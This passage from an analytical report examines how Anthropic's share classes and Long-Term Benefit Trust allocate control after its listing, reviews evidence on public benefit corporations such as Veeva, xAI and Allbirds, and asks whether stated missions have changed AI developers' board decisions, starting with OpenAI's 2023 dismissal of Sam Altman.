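| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
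| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the other three directors. The Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Its single share carries more voting power than all the Class A shares combined, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its registration statement that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

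Unlike the trust, founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. A founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F vote, so fulfilling the pledge wouldn't end that power. A founder who gave away exactly 80% would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock, and so a financial interest in the company. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

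Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest business partners out of its elections. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, excluding the extra shares that the underwriters bought. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale at the same time. Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. These partners can't vote for faster product releases, but their supply and financing contracts still give them influence.

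If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A shares and gain votes. The buyer would then share the same 49.9% with the other Class A holders, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

### The trust's slow start

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Yale law professor John Morley and the other outside lawyers who designed the trust explain the founders' thinking. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon, while its developers still faced few limits. PBC status let Anthropic's directors weigh the mission against profit, but investors could still have elected directors who cared only about profit. The lawyers therefore created Class T stock and gave it to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

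Legally, the LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no named beneficiaries. English judges rejected a trust for "benevolence and liberality" partly because nobody could control the trustee. Anthropic's lawyers addressed that problem by giving the power to enforce the trust agreement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. They can stop trustees who misuse their position, but they are also the people the trustees are supposed to watch, and the public has no power to enforce the agreement.

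The trust gained its powers in stages. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware in 2024. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November.

Filling those seats took much longer. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. In early 2026 Anthropic enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four seats. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, took one of them, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took another in April. With Narasimhan's appointment, the trust's choices made up most of the board for the first time, about 17 months after the trust gained the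 right to elect a majority.

That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. On October 7, loops found that the trust had still not replaced him. Of the remaining six directors, the trust had chosen three and the stockholders three. The certificate gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties, so he could have decided any vote that split along those lines, unless he had a conflict of interest.

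Good candidates for this board are hard to find, since many people who understand AI work for a competitor or invest in one, and loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. The delays therefore don't prove that the trustees were timid. But a trust whose main power is to choose directors does much less good while the seats are empty.

### How trustees are chosen and what they can do

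The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. The founders and investors have no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent of management, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's own power therefore allows a senior executive to hear about prospective trustees before they join. This notice gives management a chance to object privately, though not to veto a candidate.

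Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 they were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined that month.

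None of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The original trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair, although choosing directors depends at least as much on judging people as on understanding models. But a trustee who can't evaluate a safety report will find it hard to tell whether the directors are doing their job.

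Turnover among the trustees makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its purpose. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee, but by October he was no longer one. Two of the four trustees at that point had served for less than five months, and only Shah remained from the original group.

Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy in its S-1 (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They don't approve the release of a model, set its price or decide what it will refuse to do. They can advise the company and elect or remove directors.

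Under the certificate in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. Trustees reportedly receive the company's reports on a new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release, and Anthropic consults them on changes to its safety policy.

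Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. loops found a right to advance notice in the certificate, which is weaker than a veto. The trustees can probably block a decision only through the board. If Anthropic gave notice that it planned to sell a copy of its most powerful model to a foreign company, for example, the trustees could ask the directors they elected to vote against the sale, and replace any who refused with people who would. That might work for a sale that takes three months to complete, but hardly for a product launch a few days away.

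### Electing a director

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the Founder LLC chooses the other three through the general vote.

Suppose an investment fund thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety research and nominates a candidate for one of the three general seats. Every Class A holder votes for the candidate, including the fund, pension plans and employees who own stock. The candidate gets 49.9% and loses to the founders' choice. (This is generous to the fund, since the founders own a good deal of Class A stock themselves.)

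The fund has no power over the other four seats. The trustees could fill one with an expert on biological weapons, even if the founders and every investor preferred a banker. The trustees can also remove a director they elected.

According to Zinner, the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats on the seven-member board. It can therefore fill only three seats on its own, which isn't a majority. How much this matters depends on how the approval works in practice, but the trust's control of the board is a little less complete than most descriptions suggest.

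A director elected by the trust owes the same duties as any other director. Narasimhan, for example, must balance the three interests that Delaware law names and can't simply follow the trustees' instructions. The trust can choose directors who take the mission seriously, but they might still disagree with the trustees about a particular model.

### A stockholder proposal to put profit first

Suppose the fund submits a proposal asking Anthropic to stop delaying models for safety reasons unless the law requires a delay. Stockholder proposals at American companies are usually advisory, so the board could ignore this one even if it passed. It would fail if a majority of the founders opposed it, because the LLC would then cast all of its 50.1% against the proposal.

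The fund has a better chance if the founders disagree. When a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the LLC's votes generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote. If 70% of Class A votes are for the proposal, 70% of the LLC's votes are too, and it passes. A lasting split among the founders would in effect let public investors decide the general vote. Such a split is perhaps the most realistic way for investors to gain influence at Anthropic while the founders are still there, though it wouldn't give them the trust's four seats.

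Dropping PBC status altogether would be harder, because both the stockholders and the board have to approve it. The founders alone could provide a majority of the stockholder votes, so they would need to win over only the board, while an outside buyer would need to win over both groups. The trust elects most of the board, so if all seven directors voted, at least one of the trust's directors would have to support the change. The structure therefore protects Anthropic's purpose from investors much better than PBC law does by itself.

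### Overruling or removing the trust

Published accounts give different rules for overruling the trust, mainly because they describe different documents.

When Stein-Perlman read the certificate in 2024, stockholders could change the provisions on the trust in two ways. One required specified majorities of both the founders' stock and the preferred stock that investors held. The other required 75% of the voting power, not counting nonvoting preferred stock or the trust's own shares. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 75% rose to 85% in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its full powers.

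An 85% rule is strict because anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes can block a change. Some critics had worried that Amazon and Google could buy enough of Anthropic to remove the trust, but the rule excluded nonvoting stock, including theirs.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required at least 75% of the directors to approve any amendment to the articles that protected the trust. On a board of five that meant four votes, so once the trust had filled its three seats, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have had to support the change.

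By September 2026 Anthropic had amended the certificate again. In that version, loops found nothing that let stockholders override the trust. It allowed the trust's Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. The consent requirement fits Delaware's general rule that a class of stock gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that using it required a large majority of stockholders.

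The listing changed the rule again. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders would use their Class F share and the employees presumably their Class E stock, which exists to vote on a few specified protections. The 85% figure therefore applies to the private company, not the listed one.

Mowshowitz's summary doesn't include the share of employees who must agree. If a bare majority is enough, popular founders could probably win the vote within days, but if the threshold is closer to 85%, a few hundred determined employees might be able to protect the trust.

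In a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, the trustees might lose confidence in Dario Amodei, and the directors they elected might vote to dismiss him. If he and at least three other founders wanted to reverse the decision, they would have a majority of the LLC, assuming all seven are still members. If enough employees supported them, the founders and employees could overrule the trust, and outside investors would have no say.

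OpenAI's employees had no such vote, but they reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats when he returned. Anthropic has given its employees a formal way to do something similar. A vote could be healthier than a mass resignation because it leaves the company intact and gives the trustees a chance to make their case. But it also leaves the trustees weakest when they disagree with a chief executive whom the staff admires, which might be when the trust matters most.

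The trust is a stronger check if the founders are the ones who change course. If they decided to abandon safety testing to catch up with a competitor, and the trust's directors blocked them, the founders couldn't remove the trust alone. They would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, to vote against it. Some employees own a lot of Anthropic stock, which would give them a financial reason to agree. Others would probably side with the trustees.

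A hostile buyer would be in a worse position than either side. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the general vote, no Class F share and no Class E stock.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1% of the general vote. If only three were left, any two of them could control that vote.

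Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three general directors. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the directors each year. Most large American companies have abandoned it this century, making their boards more responsive to stockholders.

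If the three general seats fall in different groups, an investor would need to win three annual elections to fill them all, and would still have only three of the seven directors.

The Class T share never expires, so the trust will become more important as the founders leave. Mowshowitz overstates its role when he expects it to "run Anthropic" at that point, because the trustees can't set strategy, but they would be the only group with a secure majority of the board. The people who chose the trustees years earlier would then have more influence over Anthropic than its founders.

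Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to KSL, even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But that legal duty would lose its main safeguard. The new owner could elect four directors who cared little about the mission, and the safe harbor would protect most of their decisions.

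### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it created the trust to bring in people with no financial interest in its success. It gave the founders 50.1% of the voting power because it considers them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in the words of the filing, which Reuters reported on before its release (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026)). In September 2026 it asked existing stockholders to approve the founders' voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

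The two reasons don't fit together perfectly. If a financial stake can distort a person's judgment about safety, it can distort a founder's too. Anthropic could reply that each group makes up for what the other lacks, since the founders understand the technology and the company far better than part-time trustees do, and the trustees are independent. This is a reasonable argument for having both, but it doesn't explain why the founders can help to overrule the trust while the trust can't take away the founders' 50.1%.

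A listed company also faces more pressure than a private one. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience with an ordinary company can vote out its directors, but at Anthropic they can mostly just sell their shares. Selling can still hurt Anthropic, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock.

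Some kind of override makes sense because the trustees choose their own successors, own no stock and answer to no voters. They could become careless, fall under the influence of one strong personality, or ruin the company through an honest mistake. Anthropic has called the trust an experiment, and it is sensible to have a way to end it if it fails. Employees are a better choice to hold that power than outside investors, who would gain the most from a purely commercial Anthropic.

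### Which criticisms the filing answered

Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without its consent, but it hadn't published the details. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do "anything that stockholders don't like". Stein-Perlman was slightly reassured after reading the certificate. It contained no unpleasant surprises, and some of its protections suggested that Anthropic really wanted the trust to be independent. Stein-Perlman's main concerns remained, however.

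The listing addressed part of this criticism. Outside investors no longer seem able to remove the trust, however many shares they own, so it can do things they dislike. It is much more doubtful that the trust can do things the founders and employees dislike.

loops complained about secrecy. In early October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement between the trust and other stockholders was public. The voting agreement could have required the trust to choose directors in a certain way, in which case its independence would have been partly an illusion. loops argued that a company with a duty to humanity should let the public see who controls it. The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint two weeks later, in the article that Bilanz translated.

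Anthropic filed its S-1 four days after that article appeared. The S-1 and the final prospectus explained how the trustees choose their successors, how long they serve, whom they must notify, what they have no authority over and what happens when the founders leave. These were among the main things critics had wanted to know. The full agreements are more useful than a prospectus summary, however, because disputes over control often depend on a definition or exception that a summary leaves out.

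Other critics doubt that any structure can do what Anthropic wants. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed the S-1 with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. He had argued after OpenAI's crisis in 2023 that even creative governance struggles to restrain the profit motive, and the quick reversal of Altman's dismissal supports him. Anthropic's structure is better designed for a dispute with investors, who have almost no votes. It does less about pressure from employees with valuable stock and from executives who believe that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful competitors to do any good.

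Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The trust is part of that machinery, but its trustees work part-time and depend largely on Anthropic for information. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar weakness, but it can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the board. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Liddell and Narasimhan, both elected by the trust. They are probably better placed than the trustees to notice a problem before a release.

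The filing couldn't provide the demonstration Stein-Perlman had requested. The trust doesn't seem to have removed a director or publicly opposed Anthropic's management since 2023. That could mean the directors have served the mission well, the trustees prefer to settle disagreements in private, or the trustees don't expect to win a fight with the founders.

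## What have other companies done with their public benefit purposes?

There is little evidence that a public benefit purpose changes how companies behave. Most early benefit corporations didn't publish the reports the law required, and no study seems to have separated the effect of the legal form from that of the founders who chose it. Companies have also found the form easy to leave. xAI dropped it in 2024 without an announcement, and the shoe company Allbirds did so in 2026 with almost no votes against.

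### How many there are

Nobody knows exactly how many benefit corporations exist. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey from New York University, confirmed close to 7,000 using public records from 13 jurisdictions. Colorado had more than 3,000 and New York more than 2,000. But only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026, so the rest had probably closed or fallen behind on their state filings. The Grunin Center couldn't find a public list for Delaware, which it expects is one of the main hubs.

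Without a complete list of benefit corporations, researchers can't easily draw a representative sample. *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019) took its 1,530 companies from B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Companies known to B Lab probably care more than average about looking responsible, so a sample like this could make benefit corporations seem more diligent than they are.

The Conference Board's *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (2020), the fullest count at the time, concluded that benefit corporation laws serve some firms but haven't transformed business as their supporters promised.

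### Do they publish their reports?

B Lab's model law requires yearly public reports, so compliance is fairly easy to check. *An Early Report on Benefits Reports* (Murray, 2015) used hand-collected data on early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10% had complied, although supporters had said the new corporate form would make companies more transparent. Murray called the compliance rate "abysmal" and doubted that the required contents would achieve much even if companies supplied them.

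The laws were new in 2015, and many of the companies were small and may not have known about the duty to report. Compliance could have improved since, but most states don't check whether a company has reported. Minnesota, by contrast, revokes the benefit status of companies that fail to file. A count there would show higher compliance partly because those companies would no longer be included.

Counting reports measures only whether companies comply with a formality. A bakery that gives away bread every evening would fail if it never wrote a report, and a company with a trivial program would pass if it published one. Murray's result is therefore weak evidence about how much good the companies did. It is better evidence about enforcement, because it shows that companies could ignore a clear and inexpensive duty for years with little consequence. Neglect of a duty to balance three interests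 would be harder to notice, because that duty is much less clear.

Delaware PBCs have to send their statements only to stockholders, so outsiders can't repeat Murray's count for most of them. Horton (2019), in *Rising to Their Full Potential*, proposed a uniform disclosure system under the Securities and Exchange Commission and considered the objections that it would burden the agency, cost companies money and produce social information that is hard to interpret. The last objection is the most serious for an AI developer with a very broad purpose.

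### What they promise and how firmly

The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon examined the purposes of the most economically important PBCs and found most of these purposes too vague and aspirational to have much legal significance. The breadth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's purposes is therefore less unusual than it seems, although few other companies claim to serve all of humanity.

A company can make up for some of this vagueness by adding stronger rules to its certificate. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* covers all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded, excluding shell companies created to buy other businesses. It compares their certificates with those of conventional companies matched by state, size and years on the market, for a total of 359 certificates. Some PBCs had several clauses reinforcing their commitment, others had none, and most fell in between. They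 also varied in whether they sought B Lab's certification and whom they put on their boards.

PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have the stronger clauses. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* attributes some of the weak certificates to inexperienced lawyers and advises regulators to wait while practice improves. That may be right, but founders who want a strong commitment also have a reason to hire lawyers who know how to write one, so the founders' intent could explain both the choice of lawyers and the stronger clauses. The comparison also covers only what certificates contain, so it can't show whether a clause ever changed a decision.

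### Who invests

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) studied early-stage investments in PBCs in *The Future or Fancy?* and found that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit, were increasingly willing to invest in PBCs. Critics had expected investors to avoid companies that might put a public purpose ahead of returns. But Dorff and colleagues argue that PBC status may have been only a secondary factor in these firms' decisions.

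A record of investments shows that PBC status didn't deter these investors, but not why. They might have expected the purpose to help the business by attracting customers and staff, or they might have expected it to make no difference. The second explanation would be discouraging for anyone who hopes the form restrains companies.

Dorff and colleagues predicted that investment in PBCs would stay concentrated in small, new firms in the medium term. Anthropic and OpenAI have since raised more money than almost any private companies in history. Their fundraising doesn't fit the forecast, but it is consistent with the idea that investors care mostly about things other than whether a company is a PBC.

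### Would the founders have done the same anyway?

Suppose a researcher finds that PBCs pay their workers 10% more than similar companies do. The legal form might have caused this, because directors had to consider employees. But founders who want to treat workers well are also more likely to choose the form, and they might have paid the same wages in an ordinary corporation. Matching the companies by size and industry wouldn't solve this, because the founders' values would still differ.

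Delaware's statute makes this kind of selection likely, because a law designed for people who already want a mission will mostly attract such people. Michael Dorff, one of the researchers in the investment study, had earlier interviewed people involved in drafting the statute, as well as executives at 25 benefit corporations. According to AcaWiki's *Why Public Benefit Corporations?*, the drafters' main goal was to offer entrepreneurs a form they wanted, and helping those entrepreneurs benefit society was secondary.

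*A Strong First Step* (2026), a defense of PBCs, argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of each decision, not just the effect on profit. That is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show how many boards take the duty seriously or whether those boards would have considered the same things without the duty.

A better test would compare the same company before and after it adopted the form. The founders and the business would be roughly constant, though the board might have converted the company because it was already planning to change how the company behaved. Few large companies have converted, so there isn't much to compare. For now, individual companies' decisions to adopt, avoid or leave the form are more informative than the statistics, because they show how much the people in control were willing to give up for it.

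### Four decisions about the form

| Company | Decision | Who decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy, 2017 | Gave up B Corp certification instead of becoming a PBC | Management and the board | None |
| Veeva, 2021 | Became a PBC | The board and stockholders | More than 99% of votes cast |
| xAI, 2024 | Dropped its Nevada benefit status | Not disclosed, but Elon Musk controlled the company | Not disclosed |
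| Allbirds, 2026 | Stockholders approved dropping its Delaware PBC status | The board and stockholders | 85% of all votes |

None of these decisions seems to have led to a lawsuit over the company's public purpose.

### Etsy and its investors

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was never a benefit corporation, though people often describe it as one that investors forced out of the form. It was an ordinary Delaware corporation that received B Lab's private certification in 2012 and kept it when it listed its shares in 2015. B Lab required Etsy to become a PBC eventually to remain certified.

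In 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, criticized the company's spending and asked it to consider a sale. Other investment firms bought larger stakes. That spring the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and the company laid off more than 200 people within about two months. In November Etsy announced that it would not convert to a public benefit corporation and would let its B Corp certification lapse. Silverman said that conversion was complicated and untested for a publicly traded company.

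Silverman had a point, since no listed company had converted and Delaware then required a two-thirds vote. Etsy also hadn't firmly committed to converting before the hedge fund arrived. The investors had complained about costs and the share price, so it's hard to know whether Etsy would have converted without them. But the new management clearly didn't think keeping the certification was worth a difficult vote.

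If Etsy had already been a PBC, its directors would have had to balance employees' interests against the savings before approving the layoffs. They could probably still have approved them, because directors of a struggling company can reasonably conclude that cutting jobs protects the rest of the business, and the safe harbor would have covered that judgment. Investors would also still have elected the directors.

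### Veeva's conversion

Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, was the first listed company to become a PBC. Its stockholders approved the change in January 2021, about six months after Delaware made conversion easier, and it took effect on February 1. More than 99% of the votes cast were in favor. The chief executive, Peter Gassner, and other early holders had shares with ten votes each, but a margin that large means outside investors supported the change too.

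Their support doesn't prove that they wanted Veeva to sacrifice profits. Veeva's stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs where it operates. A successful software company would do much of that anyway. Veeva had also campaigned for years before the conversion against agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so the conversion can't explain that campaign.

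Stockholders also tend to follow the board's recommendation on whether to become a PBC. In 2021 activists submitted proposals asking several large American companies to convert. The boards opposed the proposals, which won only small shares of the vote.

### xAI's quiet exit

xAI gave up its Nevada benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It didn't announce the change. CNBC found it in state records and reported it in 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. In the meantime, the press continued to describe xAI as a PBC. Fortune (2025) did so in May 2025, a year after the company had left.

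Laws like Nevada's generally require two-thirds of the stockholders' votes to end benefit status, but xAI was private and didn't publish the result or explain its reasons. It may have wanted to avoid the reporting requirements. As The Decoder explained when xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report. Giving up benefit status after about a year ended that duty.

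SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI by the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider its public purpose when they agreed to the sale.

An early investor or employee who bought shares because of the purpose might have had grounds to complain, but would first have had to learn that the company had dropped it. Customers and the public had even less chance to object.

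### Allbirds and the change from shoes to chips

Allbirds, which sold wool sneakers, was a Delaware PBC whose stated purpose was environmental conservation. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of more than $4 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its brand and footwear business for about $39 million, according to Bloomberg's *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million* (2026).

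The company didn't wind down after all. In April it arranged to borrow up to $50 million to buy graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and began leasing them out. Its directors then unanimously asked the stockholders to drop its PBC status. Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent to stockholders before the vote, explains that the new business "would be less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation".

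That was an understatement, since AI chips use a great deal of electricity. The board also listed the effect of PBC status on "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives" among its reasons. It concluded that the change was in the best interests of the company and its stockholders.

The balancing requirement applied until the change took effect, but none of the reasons the directors listed concerns the environment or the people the company affected. Allbirds said the list wasn't exhaustive, and the directors may have discussed the environment privately. They could also have argued that the environmental purpose had little relevance once the company stopped making shoes. But a stockholder who wanted to challenge the board could reasonably have started with the omission.

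Allbirds needed two-thirds of all the votes to drop its PBC status, not just Delaware's default majority. This made no practical difference because of how the votes were divided:

| | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 6,220,796 | 1 | 6,220,796 |
| Class B | 2,540,381 | 10 | 25,403,810 |
| All stock | 8,761,177 | | 31,624,606 |

The change needed two-thirds of the total vote, or about 21.1 million votes. The Class B holders had 25.4 million, or 80%, so they could pass it even if every Class A holder opposed it.

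On June 3, 2026, the change received 26,898,660 votes in favor, about 85% of all eligible votes, and 28,038 against, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). If all the Class B shares voted in favor, only about a quarter of the Class A shares did. Nearly all the rest didn't vote, which had the same legal effect as voting no.

Stockholders who disagreed had no right to have the company buy their shares at a fair price. They would also have struggled to sue over the balancing requirement on their own, because the 28,038 votes against represented at most 0.3% of the company's shares, far below the 2% threshold. The $2 million alternative would have been no easier to meet, because the company, now called Smartbird, has a market value of only about $28 million, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Smartbird Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

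### When those in control can repeal the purpose

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the PBC statute provides when stockholders can so easily vote to abandon the form. Part of the answer is that leaving can still hurt the company, which might lose customers who liked its mission or employees who joined because of it.

Suppose dropping the public benefit purpose would cost a company's controlling stockholders $50 million. They have little reason to drop it over a decision that costs them $10 million, so the directors have some freedom to serve the public. But if the directors plan to give up $300 million, dropping the purpose becomes cheaper for the stockholders. Directors who expect this may never propose the larger sacrifice, in which case the purpose loses much of its force even though no one has repealed it.

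Allbirds probably had little to lose by giving up its public benefit status, since it had already agreed to sell the brand that attracted environmentally minded customers. A leading AI developer would have more to lose, because researchers might resign and governments that had trusted its promises might regulate it more strictly. But its controlling stockholders could also have far more to gain, since a single delayed model can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

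A higher voting threshold doesn't help if the people who want to leave already have enough votes to meet it. Allbirds' two-thirds rule would have been a serious obstacle for an outside investor, but not for the Class B holders. It's more effective to require the consent of someone who doesn't profit from leaving. OpenAI needs its nonprofit's written approval to change its purpose, and Anthropic needs the support of a board mostly elected by its trust. Neither xAI nor Allbirds seems to have had an independent body with that power.

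Winston (2018) describes managerial freedom as the aim of the public benefit corporation form. The exits suggest that this freedom is of limited use while stockholders choose the managers and can take it away.

Broad purposes also make a formal exit less necessary. Allbirds's narrow purpose didn't prevent its move into leasing computer chips. But because the company couldn't plausibly describe that business as environmental conservation, its directors had to announce the change, give reasons and hold a stockholder vote. A company whose purpose is to benefit humanity could change its business just as drastically and argue that the new business also benefits humanity. It might never need to repeal its purpose, so its stockholders might never get to vote on whether the company had abandoned it.

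## Has a stated mission ever changed what the directors of an AI developer decided?

No public evidence proves that a stated mission has changed what an AI developer's directors decided. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made sacrifices for safety, but executives seem to have made most of those decisions, and they either already wanted to or had commercial reasons to. The closest cases are the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and two model delays that its safety committee requested.

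### A test for whether a purpose binds

A purpose binds directors when it makes them decide otherwise than they would have decided without it. A convincing example would meet three conditions:

- The decision cost the company a significant amount of money or a competitive advantage.
- A record from the time shows that the purpose was the reason.
- There are grounds to think that the same people would otherwise have decided differently.

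Suppose a board votes four to three to delay a model, at a cost of $300 million. If one of the four tells her colleagues that she would launch it at an ordinary company but can't reconcile a launch with this company's stated purpose, the purpose has changed the decision. If all four had worried about AI risk for years and would have voted for a delay at any company, the purpose hasn't changed the decision, even if the minutes quote the certificate of incorporation at length.

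The last condition is the hardest to meet because people who choose a mission usually believe in it already. Researchers struggle to measure the effect of the PBC form for the same reason.

The test can also miss real effects. Executives who expect the board to reject a reckless plan may never propose it, leaving no decision to examine. A case that fails the test therefore shows only that nobody has proved an effect.

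| Decision | Cost | Purpose recorded as the reason? | Would the same people have decided otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Nearly the whole company | Partly | Possibly, for a few days |
| OpenAI's safety committee asks for two delays, by May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Possibly |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of research and an abandoned training run | Safety, but not the mission specifically | Probably not |
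| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Safety, but not the certificate | Probably not |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly far more | Conscience and safety | Probably not |
| Anthropic pledges 5% of its stock, October 2026 | About $75 billion at the listing valuation | Yes | Unclear |

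### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They restated their commitment to the mission in the same announcement but didn't explain how Altman had endangered it. He returned as chief executive four days later.

The dismissal at OpenAI is the only case in which directors clearly made the decision themselves, against the wishes of management. It put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the staff had carried out their threat to leave, OpenAI would have kept its models and contracts but would have had hardly anyone to work on them.

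It is much less clear that the mission was the reason. Stokel-Walker recalls that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. That counts against the popular story that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous product. The mission could still have mattered, since a board that supervises powerful technology on the public's behalf has a special need for honest information. But ordinary boards also regularly fire chief executives they don't trust.

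The directors' actions over the following weekend are better evidence. Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A director of an ordinary company could not safely take that position, because its stockholders would lose everything. An ordinary board facing the loss of nearly all its staff would probably have given in sooner. The mission may therefore have led OpenAI's directors to hold out for a few days, though they might also have done so because they still distrusted Altman.

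The directors' eventual decision to take Altman back doesn't prove that they abandoned the mission. Microsoft had offered to hire him and the employees who followed him, so they could have continued the same work at a conventional company, outside the nonprofit's control. A director who cared only about humanity could reasonably have preferred to reinstate him.

Even on the most generous interpretation, the episode is weak evidence about PBCs, because these directors ran a charity and did not have to balance its mission against investors' returns.

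### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

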